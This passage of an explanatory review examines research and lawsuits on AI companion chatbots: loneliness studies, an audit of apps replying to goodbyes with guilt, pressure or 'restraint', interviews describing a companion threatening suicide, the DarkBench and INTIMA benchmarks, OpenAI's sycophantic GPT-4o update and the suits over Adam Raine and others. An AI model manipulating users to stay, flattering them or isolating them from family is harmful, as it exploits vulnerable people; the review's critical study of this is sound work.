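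People who discussed emotional matters with the chatbot for a month had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the emotional group was no worse off than the 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the politics group was better off than them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit they could have had elsewhere. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomise people between the two studies.

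### Studies published in 2026

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, followed adults in four countries for a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, which were four months apart. At any one time, between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially, for example for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

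In a survey by Folk and Dunn, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. This would mean that loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other, but the evidence for the second effect depends on how loneliness is measured. The survey measured emotional isolation with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, less connected people still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore firmer than the evidence that chatbots worsen it. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

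*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI in the United States and later resurveyed 439 of them. It concludes that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being because people spend less time with other humans. That explanation is plausible, but the researchers asked about time spent with people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether anyone's human contact had fallen. People with little company may have been more likely to keep using the app. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and they may have differed from those who did.

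*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which 306 people gave up AI for 14 days and a control group of 319 gave it up for one day. Loneliness fell slightly more in the 14-day group, and the difference was statistically significant (coefficient −0.099, p = 0.028). Time spent socialising also rose more in that group, but despite the paper's title, this difference was not significant (p = 0.077).

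This trial comes closest to the comparison that the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. Its result suggests causation, but participants knew they were giving up AI for two weeks, so they may have expected to feel better or made plans with friends to fill the time. They also gave up every kind of AI, including help with work, so the trial cannot show that companionship was responsible.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

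In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of reliance or crisis. The estimates accompanied *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which announced an update made with more than 170 mental health experts. The company said the update had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports that in a given week, 0.15% of users had conversations that indicated heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. An estimated 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* says OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. On that figure, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week.

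The head count measures how many people a chatbot's replies could help or harm, not how many people ChatGPT made suicidal or dependent. Among 800 million people, many would be in crisis in any given week even without chatbots, and some of those using a chatbot would mention it there. Estimating ChatGPT's contribution requires knowing how the same people, or very similar people, would have fared without it.

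OpenAI also cautioned that the estimates may be unreliable because these conversations are so rare. A detector that wrongly flagged only one ordinary user in a thousand would be excellent for most purposes, but its mistakes alone would come to 0.10% of users, or two-thirds of the reported share. A detector can also miss people who hide their distress. And because different people may show signs in different weeks, the number affected over a year could be much higher than 1.2 million.

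OpenAI later added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, as it explains in *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*. The added tests check whether the model's replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment. OpenAI deliberately built them from difficult cases, so the failure rate does not show how often ordinary users get such replies, let alone how many users are dependent.

### Average users, heavy users and minors

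A few weeks of moderate use seem to bring the average adult brief comfort but little lasting benefit or harm. A warmer chatbot makes people somewhat more attached. Heavy users are worse off on average, and loneliness is probably one reason they use chatbots so much. The year-long survey and the deactivation trial both give some evidence that heavy use then deepens their loneliness, but this remains uncertain.

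These findings can't safely be generalized to minors, because Kirk and colleagues, Folk and Dunn, and the Character.AI study enrolled only adults. The lawsuits against Character.AI mostly concern teenagers. Researchers would find it hard to justify a trial that tried to make 14-year-olds attached to a chatbot, but they could more easily ask teenagers to use one less, or follow them over time. Until such studies exist, little average harm in adults is a poor reason to consider companions safe for children.

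The trials also provide little evidence about rare catastrophes. If a month of chatbot use caused a severe crisis in one user in 10,000, that would be 80,000 people among 800 million users, but a trial with 981 participants would have only about a 9% chance of including even one of them. Even then, the researchers could not tell whether the crisis would have happened anyway.

Averages can also hide harm that is less rare. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to target the 2% of users who were vulnerable. If warm chatbots lowered the emotional health of 2% of people by one standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. The British trial's estimate of zero had a margin of error of ±0.05, so it is compatible with harm on that scale.

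Trials of this kind are also safer than ordinary chatbot use. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants throughout, and conversations lasted minutes a day for a month, whereas Sewell Setzer used Character.AI for ten months. To find rare harms, researchers would probably need to compare the earlier chatbot use of people who had a crisis with that of similar people who did not. That requires detailed usage records, and the companies hold most of them.

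## Messages that keep users from leaving

Dependence on a chatbot is weak evidence of manipulation on its own, because people can come to depend on one that only keeps them company. A reply that presses a user to stay after she says goodbye is stronger evidence, because it goes against what she has just said she wants. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp, combines an audit of six apps with experiments on whether such replies keep users from leaving.

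De Freitas and his coauthors first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot, since many users simply close the app. In three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in 23.2%, 11.5% and 11.8% of cases. Goodbyes were much more common after longer conversations, so the most engaged users are also the most likely to see how a chatbot responds to a goodbye. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that a goodbye matters to an app because the user has voluntarily signaled that she is about to leave. A company that earns money from engagement is then tempted to act on that signal.

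### The audit of 1,200 goodbyes

The researchers chose five popular companion apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai). For contrast, they added Flourish, a wellness app that they expected not to manipulate its users. Flourish is run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It opened with a question or casual remark, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers recorded the companion's next reply. They did this 200 times per app, each time with a new account or a fresh conversation so that the app's memory of earlier chats could not affect the result. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

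| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit (the user is leaving too soon) | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect (leaving hurts the chatbot) | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | An offer to show the user a selfie | 16% |
| Restraint | The chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
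| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the conversation | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz's characters used at least one tactic in 59% of their replies, and Talkie's in 57%. The rate was 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. None of Flourish's 200 replies used any.

Leaving out Flourish, the average was 37.4%, or 374 replies in 1,000. An earlier version of the paper gave 43%, apparently because the researchers later revised their counts. Including Flourish would lower the average to 31%, so it does not explain the difference. The revised paper's closing discussion still refers to nearly half of all replies, which looks like a remnant of the old figure. The latest counts for each app give 37.4%, so that is the figure to use.

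If users say goodbye in 12–23% of conversations and 37% of the replies to those goodbyes are manipulative, roughly 4–9% of conversations include a manipulative reply. Someone who chats once a day would see one about every two or three weeks. This is a rough estimate, because the two rates come from different sets of conversations and heavy users say goodbye more often.

Some of the replies are also mild. A friend might well ask "You're leaving already?", and it hardly bypasses anyone's judgment. But excluding every reply in that category would only lower the average for the five apps from 37% to about 25%.

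The apps' replies were real, but GPT-4o played the user, so what the paper's abstract calls "real farewells" were simulated. A person who had confided in the same companion for a year might get quite different replies from those GPT-4o got after four exchanges, and the audit doesn't show whether they would be better or worse. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked at random from the popular characters on the screen, so the rates for those apps partly reflect users' taste in characters. The two people who classified the replies knew what the study expected to find, although they agreed on nearly all of them.

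### Whether the tactics work

The researchers built their own companion, Jessie, on GPT-4. In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes, saw a notice that their required time was over, and sent a goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's reply, which either used one of five tactics from the audit or simply wished the participant a calm and peaceful day. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

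All five tactics kept people in the chat longer. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which other participants rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that replied this way.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages (average) | Further seconds (average) | Intent to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
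| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's best-known result is a rise of up to 14 times in messages after the goodbye, from 0.23 with the neutral reply to 3.60 with the most effective tactic. The multiple is so large because people who got the neutral reply wrote almost nothing. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added a little over three messages and 82 seconds.

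Even that effect may come partly from something other than manipulation. The neutral reply closed the conversation. In the fear-of-missing-out reply, Jessie mentioned wanting to say one more thing, and participants had to write back to find out what it was. The experiment had no harmless reply that also invited an answer, such as an offer to set a reminder, so it can't separate the effect of the tactic from the effect of leaving an exchange unfinished. Participants also said goodbye because they were instructed to, so they may have had less reason to leave than someone who needs to sleep.

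### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and keen to continue they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how much of each tactic's effect came through each feeling. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time, a pattern that would fit a short, irritated retort. Neither enjoyment nor guilt played a significant part. This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between replies, because the researchers could randomly assign the replies but not the feelings.

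The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote at least once more after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. Participants continued out of curiosity in 31% and pushed back in 15%. When Jessie claimed to exist solely for the user, more than half of those who answered were polite, and some reassured the chatbot. When it described grabbing the user's arm, a third reacted badly, and one participant asked whether it was threatening them.

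Much of the extra engagement was therefore people saying goodbye a second time. The harm to these participants looks trivial, but the result raises a concern about training, because a reward that depends on whether the user writes again, like Chai's, would count an annoyed second goodbye as a success.

Guilt may matter more in established relationships. The researchers had doubted that it would have much effect on people who had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, they compared goodbyes after 5-minute and 15-minute conversations. The fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after both. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 and left enjoyment at about 57. So this tactic works on people who barely know the chatbot, but the experiment did not test how a guilt appeal affects someone after six months.

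### The cost to the company

A third experiment tested whether the tactics might backfire on a company. The 1,137 participants read a short exchange on a fictional app rather than chatting themselves. In the exchange, a user said "I'm going to head off now" and the chatbot gave one of the same five replies or a neutral one.

Participants rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Restraint and emotional neglect made them much more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved a lawsuit. Pressure to respond had a smaller effect on their inclination to quit and to warn others. The fear-of-missing-out reply, which had kept people chatting longest, had no significant effect on any of the three.

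A company that tried each tactic and tracked the results would therefore have a commercial reason to drop the crude ones and keep the subtle one. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, an interview with Karpas (2026), De Freitas calls tactics that people fail to notice particularly pernicious and suggests that regulators may need to define which tactics are acceptable. He adds that people are not very good at detecting the subtle one. However, when researchers asked directly, people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they may be able to recognise it and still not mind it much. A 2026 summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports that perceiving manipulative intent reduces the engagement that comes from curiosity. If so, teaching people to recognise the tactic might weaken it.

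The ratings measure what people expect to do after reading two lines of text. Someone attached to a companion may put up with behaviour that would make someone else delete the app, so real users might quit less often than these figures suggest.

The abstract gives a total of 3,300 nationally representative adults for the experiments, but the three final samples add up to 3,458, and the researchers describe only the last two as nationally representative. None of the experiments included children, though companies already sell companions for them, including talking stuffed animals for children as young as three, according to Knox and colleagues.

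### Sixteen relationships

Participants had only just met Jessie and had little to lose by leaving her. Chen and Hiniker studied much longer relationships. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romance with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared chat excerpts in response to diary prompts, such as one about a bedtime conversation.

Several described something like the tactics in the audit, but spread over weeks or months:

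- One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. Her companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything". When she logged in several years later to take part in the study, it wrote that it had missed her.
- A man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he set about finding out what was worrying it.
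- A woman's companion on an app called BIMOBIMO would argue with her and then block her. Winning him back used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay for more.
- A woman on Character.AI tried to break up with a companion that had insulted her and objected to her clothes. It threatened to kill itself if she left. She knew that it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her so much that she was afraid to try another such relationship.

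Not every companion discouraged its user from leaving. When the woman on Replika said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that it might be good for her, but added that she would always have it.

Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interest and not their own. The idea is older than chatbots. Some websites word the button for declining an offer to make users ashamed to press it, and characters in some children's apps urge the child to do things. Companion chatbots add a relationship the user wants to protect. On BIMOBIMO, trying to make up after a quarrel, which usually helps relationships last, led to a paywall.

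The study is good evidence that such things happen, but it cannot show how often. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly through online forums and approached some people who had written publicly about their relationships. Participants also chose which excerpts to share, and may have picked the most dramatic or left out the most embarrassing.

The paper's conclusion that these systems are "designed to hold onto their users" goes further than its evidence. The researchers saw messages and heard how users interpreted them, but did not see how the companies instructed or trained their models. Somebody at BIMOBIMO decided to limit free messages, but that doesn't show that anyone decided the boyfriend should pick fights. Another user wrote the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a figure in a book who had a mental illness, and the woman who fell for it did not know the book. Other participants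 in the study had relationships with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which their developers offer mainly as general assistants.

### Benchmarks for manipulative and companion-like behaviour

An audit of apps tests finished products. Researchers can also test the underlying models with a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts that they give to every model and score the same way. A benchmark makes developers easier to compare and removes the influence of an app's own instructions and characters.

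*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of dark pattern. Three language models judged the answers. One of the six patterns, "user retention", covers attempts to foster a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. It appeared in 77% of answers to the prompts designed to provoke it, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The equivalent average for sycophancy, another of the six, was 13%.

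The 77% is not comparable with the audit's 37%. It comes from prompts designed to elicit the behaviour, so it does not measure how the models ordinarily behave, and its category concerns friendship rather than goodbyes. Developers have since replaced all 14 models, which date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are best read as a historical baseline.

Kran and colleagues suggest that a developer's values and policies affect its models' scores, because models from the same company had similar averages across the six categories. The pattern is much weaker for user retention, where Anthropic's four models ranged from 41% to 84% and OpenAI's from 65% to 95%. A company with a settled policy on friendship with users would probably have produced more consistent scores, so these look more like a by-product of training that nobody monitored closely.

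A second benchmark, *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), deals directly with companionship. Kaffee and colleagues identified 31 behaviours, such as naming the chatbot, declaring love or mentioning grief, from 53 Reddit posts in which people described their relationships with chatbots. They then had language models write 368 prompts expressing these behaviours. Another model judged whether each answer reinforced companionship, for example by claiming feelings, or maintained a boundary, for example by suggesting that the user talk to a friend.

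All four models tested in 2025 reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. The tendency was strongest in Google's Gemma-3 and weakest in Microsoft's Phi-4. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini fell in between, with different weak points. When users expressed love or friendship, Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person. When users disclosed loneliness or distress, Claude set about as few boundaries as Gemma-3, while o3-mini set more. Presenting the chatbot as better than human company was the most worrying trait and the rarest in all four models.

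The benchmark counts follow-up questions as a way of retaining users and validation as a form of sycophancy, so a kind answer to a grieving person can score high for reinforcing companionship. A high score is therefore not a measure of manipulation. The benchmark is more useful for finding inconsistency. All four models were able to set boundaries, since they explained their limits when users claimed that the chatbot was growing or learning, but they did so less reliably when users were emotionally dependent on them.

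Kaffee and colleagues conclude that companion-like behaviour emerges naturally from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If so, an app could become clingy without anyone designing it to be. But they tested only tuned models. They would need to give the same prompts to the untuned versions to show that tuning was the cause.

Both benchmarks score an answer to a single message, but companion users bring a long history to each message. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, tested whether that history affects the answers. They had a language model play users who confided more or less over a conversation, then compared the chatbots' answers to equally personal messages. The answers varied with how much the user had confided in total, particularly in whether the chatbot accepted or challenged the user's view. The difference usually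 lasted for several turns after the user returned to small talk.

They also compared chatbots with humans giving emotional support in an existing collection of conversations. On several behaviours, the two differed most consistently when the person being supported pulled back after opening up. Saying goodbye is one way of pulling back, so the fixed-prompt benchmarks and an audit with only four exchanges may miss how chatbots respond to the people who have confided most.

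### Designed, copied or learned

Karpas compares AI companions to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy containing a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. The Tamagotchi's makers programmed its neediness. A needy message from a chatbot could come from the company's instructions, a user-written character, fiction in the training text or a reward for engagement, and an audit of outputs cannot show which. De Freitas and his co-authors leave open both the source of the messages and whether the companies know how common the tactics are.

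In the results, Flourish sent no messages to keep users from leaving. It differed from the other apps in its purpose, and it was the only one that sold no premium add-ons at the time. It may also have used a different model or different instructions. The comparison therefore shows that the other companies could have avoided such messages, which matters for judging their responsibility, but it doesn't show what caused the messages.

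Chai has published an account of training for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics. This is only weak evidence against the theory that engagement rewards are the main cause, because Chai may have changed its methods since 2023 and the other companies may use stronger rewards that they have not disclosed.

The mix of tactics is more informative, because the two most common in the audit, premature exit and emotional neglect, were the two least effective in the experiment. Fear of missing out was by far the most effective, but accounted for only 16% of the manipulative replies. A system that had learned from millions of goodbyes which replies keep people talking should have used it more often. The actual mix looks more like what a model would learn from romantic fiction, in which lovers often plead with each other to stay but seldom offer an inducement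 such as a selfie. It would also fit a designer who guessed which tactics work and never tested them. This inference assumes that the tactics work about as well on attached users as they did on strangers, which is least likely to be true of guilt.

A company could largely determine in an afternoon why its chatbot guilt-trips users who say goodbye. It could remove its own instructions and the character's description from the prompt, repeat the goodbyes, and see whether the guilt trips stopped. It could also give its reward model pairs of replies to the same goodbye, one that accepts it graciously and one that pressures the user to stay, and check which scored higher.

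Outsiders can do only part of this. They could give popular character descriptions to an openly available model that its developer had not trained for engagement, and say goodbye to it a few thousand times. If its replies urged the user to stay as often as the apps' replies do, imitation and character-writing would be enough to explain the audit's findings. If they did so much less often, the companies' own instructions and training would become a more likely cause.

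## GPT-4o and the lawsuits against OpenAI, 2025–2026

In spring 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI gave a rare public explanation of the cause. That August a California couple sued the company over the death of their 16-year-old son, and dozens of other plaintiffs followed. The argument over manipulation, which had begun with apps sold as friends and lovers, now also concerned a general assistant that people used for homework. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

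### The update of April 2025

OpenAI published that short account on 29 April 2025, as it withdrew the update. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive acts and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains each version of the model by reinforcement learning with several rewards, which reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. How OpenAI weights these rewards affects how the model behaves. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the chatbot used its memory of earlier conversations and included more recent data.

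OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement. It now believed that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.70 on the main reward and 0.50 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.60 and 0.80. If user ratings make up 15% of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher, 0.67 to 0.63. If they make up 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. Two changes that each raised the share of user ratings by 15 percentage points could therefore look safe when tested separately but lead the model to favor flattery when combined.

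This is better evidence about a cause than any audit of a chatbot's replies, because OpenAI could inspect its own training and had little to gain by blaming it. But the company called its assessment an early one, and neither account includes an experiment that removes one change at a time. User ratings probably contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much. OpenAI also didn't report whether vulnerable users got worse replies than others, as happened in the 2024 experiment by Williams and colleagues that anticipated this kind of training.

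### Why OpenAI released it

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automatic tests, had expert staff talk to the model, checked its safety and tried it on a small number of users. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the users liked the new version. Some staff testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users, so a model that harmed a well-meaning user by agreeing with him could pass.

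OpenAI judged trials with users partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal it had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore do better in the trial. The testers' unease was the main warning the company had, but it launched anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

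OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including those involving deception or personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer volunteers an early trial and announce even subtle changes publicly. It acknowledged that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

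Another remedy may be less reassuring. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help, since people may regret flattery once they have acted on it, but much depends on how the company measures satisfaction. If it counted return visits, it could mistake dependence for satisfaction. In the 2022 simulations of recommender systems, rewarding the system over a longer period made the manipulation worse.

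### Protests and retirement

The rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, so the model stayed in use. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company let paying subscribers go back to the old model. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite renewed protests.

As with Replika in 2023, the protests are better evidence of attachment than of manipulation. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users were campaigning to keep it and a growing number of plaintiffs were calling it defective.

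### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide on 11 April, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update played no part in his death. The Raines object to GPT-4o as OpenAI had offered it since May 2024.

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* sets out the allegations by Adam's parents most fully. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By late autumn he was telling it about his loneliness and anxiety, and about feeling nothing after his dog and his grandmother died. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant within months, and that his use grew from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March.

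Adam's parents also allege that the chatbot drew him away from his family. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see, but that it had "seen it all". When he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plan and stop him, it urged him to keep the evidence hidden. His parents say it also gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note.

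The reply about the brother comes close to manipulation in the ordinary sense, because it disparages a relationship that competed with the chatbot. Simple agreement does not explain it well, since Adam had just said he was close to his brother. In the Texas case against Character.AI, by contrast, the teenager was already complaining about his parents. But the reply to Adam is one exchange among thousands, and imitation of fiction could again explain it.

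The parents attribute such replies to deliberate design, citing five features of GPT-4o: its memory for intimate details, human-like manner, sycophancy, tendency to prompt another message and constant availability. They also describe how OpenAI rewrote its chatbot rules, which it has published since 2024 in a document called the Model Spec.

| Date | Rule on self-harm, as the complaint quotes it |
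|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and do not change or quit the conversation |
| February 2025 | Take extra care in risky situations and try to prevent imminent harm; self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content |

The parents believe OpenAI stopped requiring refusals because refusals cut conversations short. The rules alone don't establish that motive. The parents read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text they quote covers only content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. Concern for a suicidal person could also lead a company to tell its chatbot not to end the conversation. Internal records might show which motive mattered more.

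Some of the alleged replies also broke the newer rules, which still required the chatbot to encourage people to seek support and not to enable self-harm. The complaint therefore combines two different faults: OpenAI's deliberate policy of staying in the conversation, and rule-breaking replies that perhaps nobody chose.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI described one way such violations can happen. It wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point to a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The complaint also cites figures OpenAI published with GPT-5, which show that GPT-4o scored 100% on single prompts requesting self-harm instructions but 73.5% on tests with several turns. The longer tests may also have been harder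 in other ways. Still, if OpenAI relied mainly on single prompts, as the parents allege, it was not testing the long conversations that a dependent user has.

### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company denied causing Adam Raine's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. He had also told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reported that OpenAI also said he told the chatbot in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

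PolitiFact reported that OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied in a statement quoted by PC Gamer that Adam had used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI's strongest point is Adam's history of suicidal thoughts. His parents' own complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so the chatbot almost certainly did not give him the idea. But it could still have made things worse, and someone already at risk may be the easiest person to push further.

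The 100 referrals are weaker evidence than they seem. The complaint says Adam sent over 300 messages in a single day in his final weeks, so 100 referrals over several months could be a small share of the chatbot's replies. They also fit the pattern OpenAI itself described, in which the chatbot recommends a hotline but later fails to respond safely. The terms of use may affect liability, but they don't show how the chatbot treated Adam.

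OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, which needed more context. The objection concerns which messages were quoted, not whether they are real. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December the family chose to keep only some of them sealed. A full transcript could show how often the chatbot recommended other people, how often it competed with them, and whether it kept Adam talking when he tried to stop.

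### Seven more suits

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, which had brought Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, filed seven suits against OpenAI. Their petition to have the cases handled together summarises them and accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026).

Four of the suits concern the suicides of Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti (48). In the other three, Hannah Madden (32) and Jacob Irwin (30) allege that ChatGPT caused them delusions and suicidal thoughts, and Allan Brooks (48) alleges that it caused him delusions. Delusions that grow during long chatbot conversations are informally called AI psychosis, which is not a diagnosis. The families of the four who died also rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and Shamblin's parents allege manslaughter.

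The petition is unreliable on the details of individual cases. It gives Enneking's age as 26 in one place and 32 in another, and it lists wrongful death among the claims of Madden and Irwin. It also attributes delusional disorder to all eight people, including Adam Raine, although his parents' complaint centres on dependence and suicidal thoughts.

The eight complaints are not eight independent observations of the same design, because the theory that connects users' chat records to OpenAI's intentions comes largely from one group of lawyers. The petition describes GPT-4o's dependence-building features in almost the same words as the Raines' complaint, and Tech Justice Law helped prepare the original version of that complaint. Each user's chat records are still separate evidence.

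### Two suits over one murder

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued in December. According to Hoodline (2025), the estate alleges that ChatGPT endorsed his belief that a home printer was a surveillance device, portrayed his mother as an enemy and "fostered his emotional dependence". Fortune (2025) reported that the estate also accuses Altman of overriding safety objections to GPT-4o, and Microsoft of approving its release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut testing short.

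The estate relies partly on screenshots and publicly posted videos, which may not be typical of the conversations. It says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full chat history.

This case looks more like pure sycophancy than Adam Raine's does. Soelberg already suspected his mother, so a chatbot that only agreed with him would have reinforced his suspicion. For a paranoid man, that could be as dangerous as deliberate isolation, but it could happen without the model competing with relatives for his attention or the company wanting it to.

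Soelberg's own estate brought a separate suit in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss it or pause it while the state case went ahead, but he refused, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported in April. He reasoned that the two cases raise different questions, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. One concerns whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that led to harm to another person, and the other whether it did so in a way that led to self-harm. The two courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

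### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

California allows one judge to manage related cases from different counties, so that witnesses don't testify repeatedly and courts don't contradict each other. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy approved this for 12 suits against OpenAI. The company supported the plan, but the Raines and First County Bank, which represents Adams's estate, opposed it. They may have feared delay, because the order also paused every case until a new judge took over.

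The state's Judicial Council then centralised the suits in San Francisco as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman, who oversees the proceeding, appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. He warned that he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate.

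The proceeding had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In their petition, the plaintiffs had argued that the original cases share several questions: whether GPT-4o was unreasonably dangerous, whether OpenAI tested it adequately, whether OpenAI failed to warn people, and whether it designed particular features to make them dependent. The coordinated cases remain separate, and a jury could find GPT-4o defective but still decide that it did not cause a particular death.

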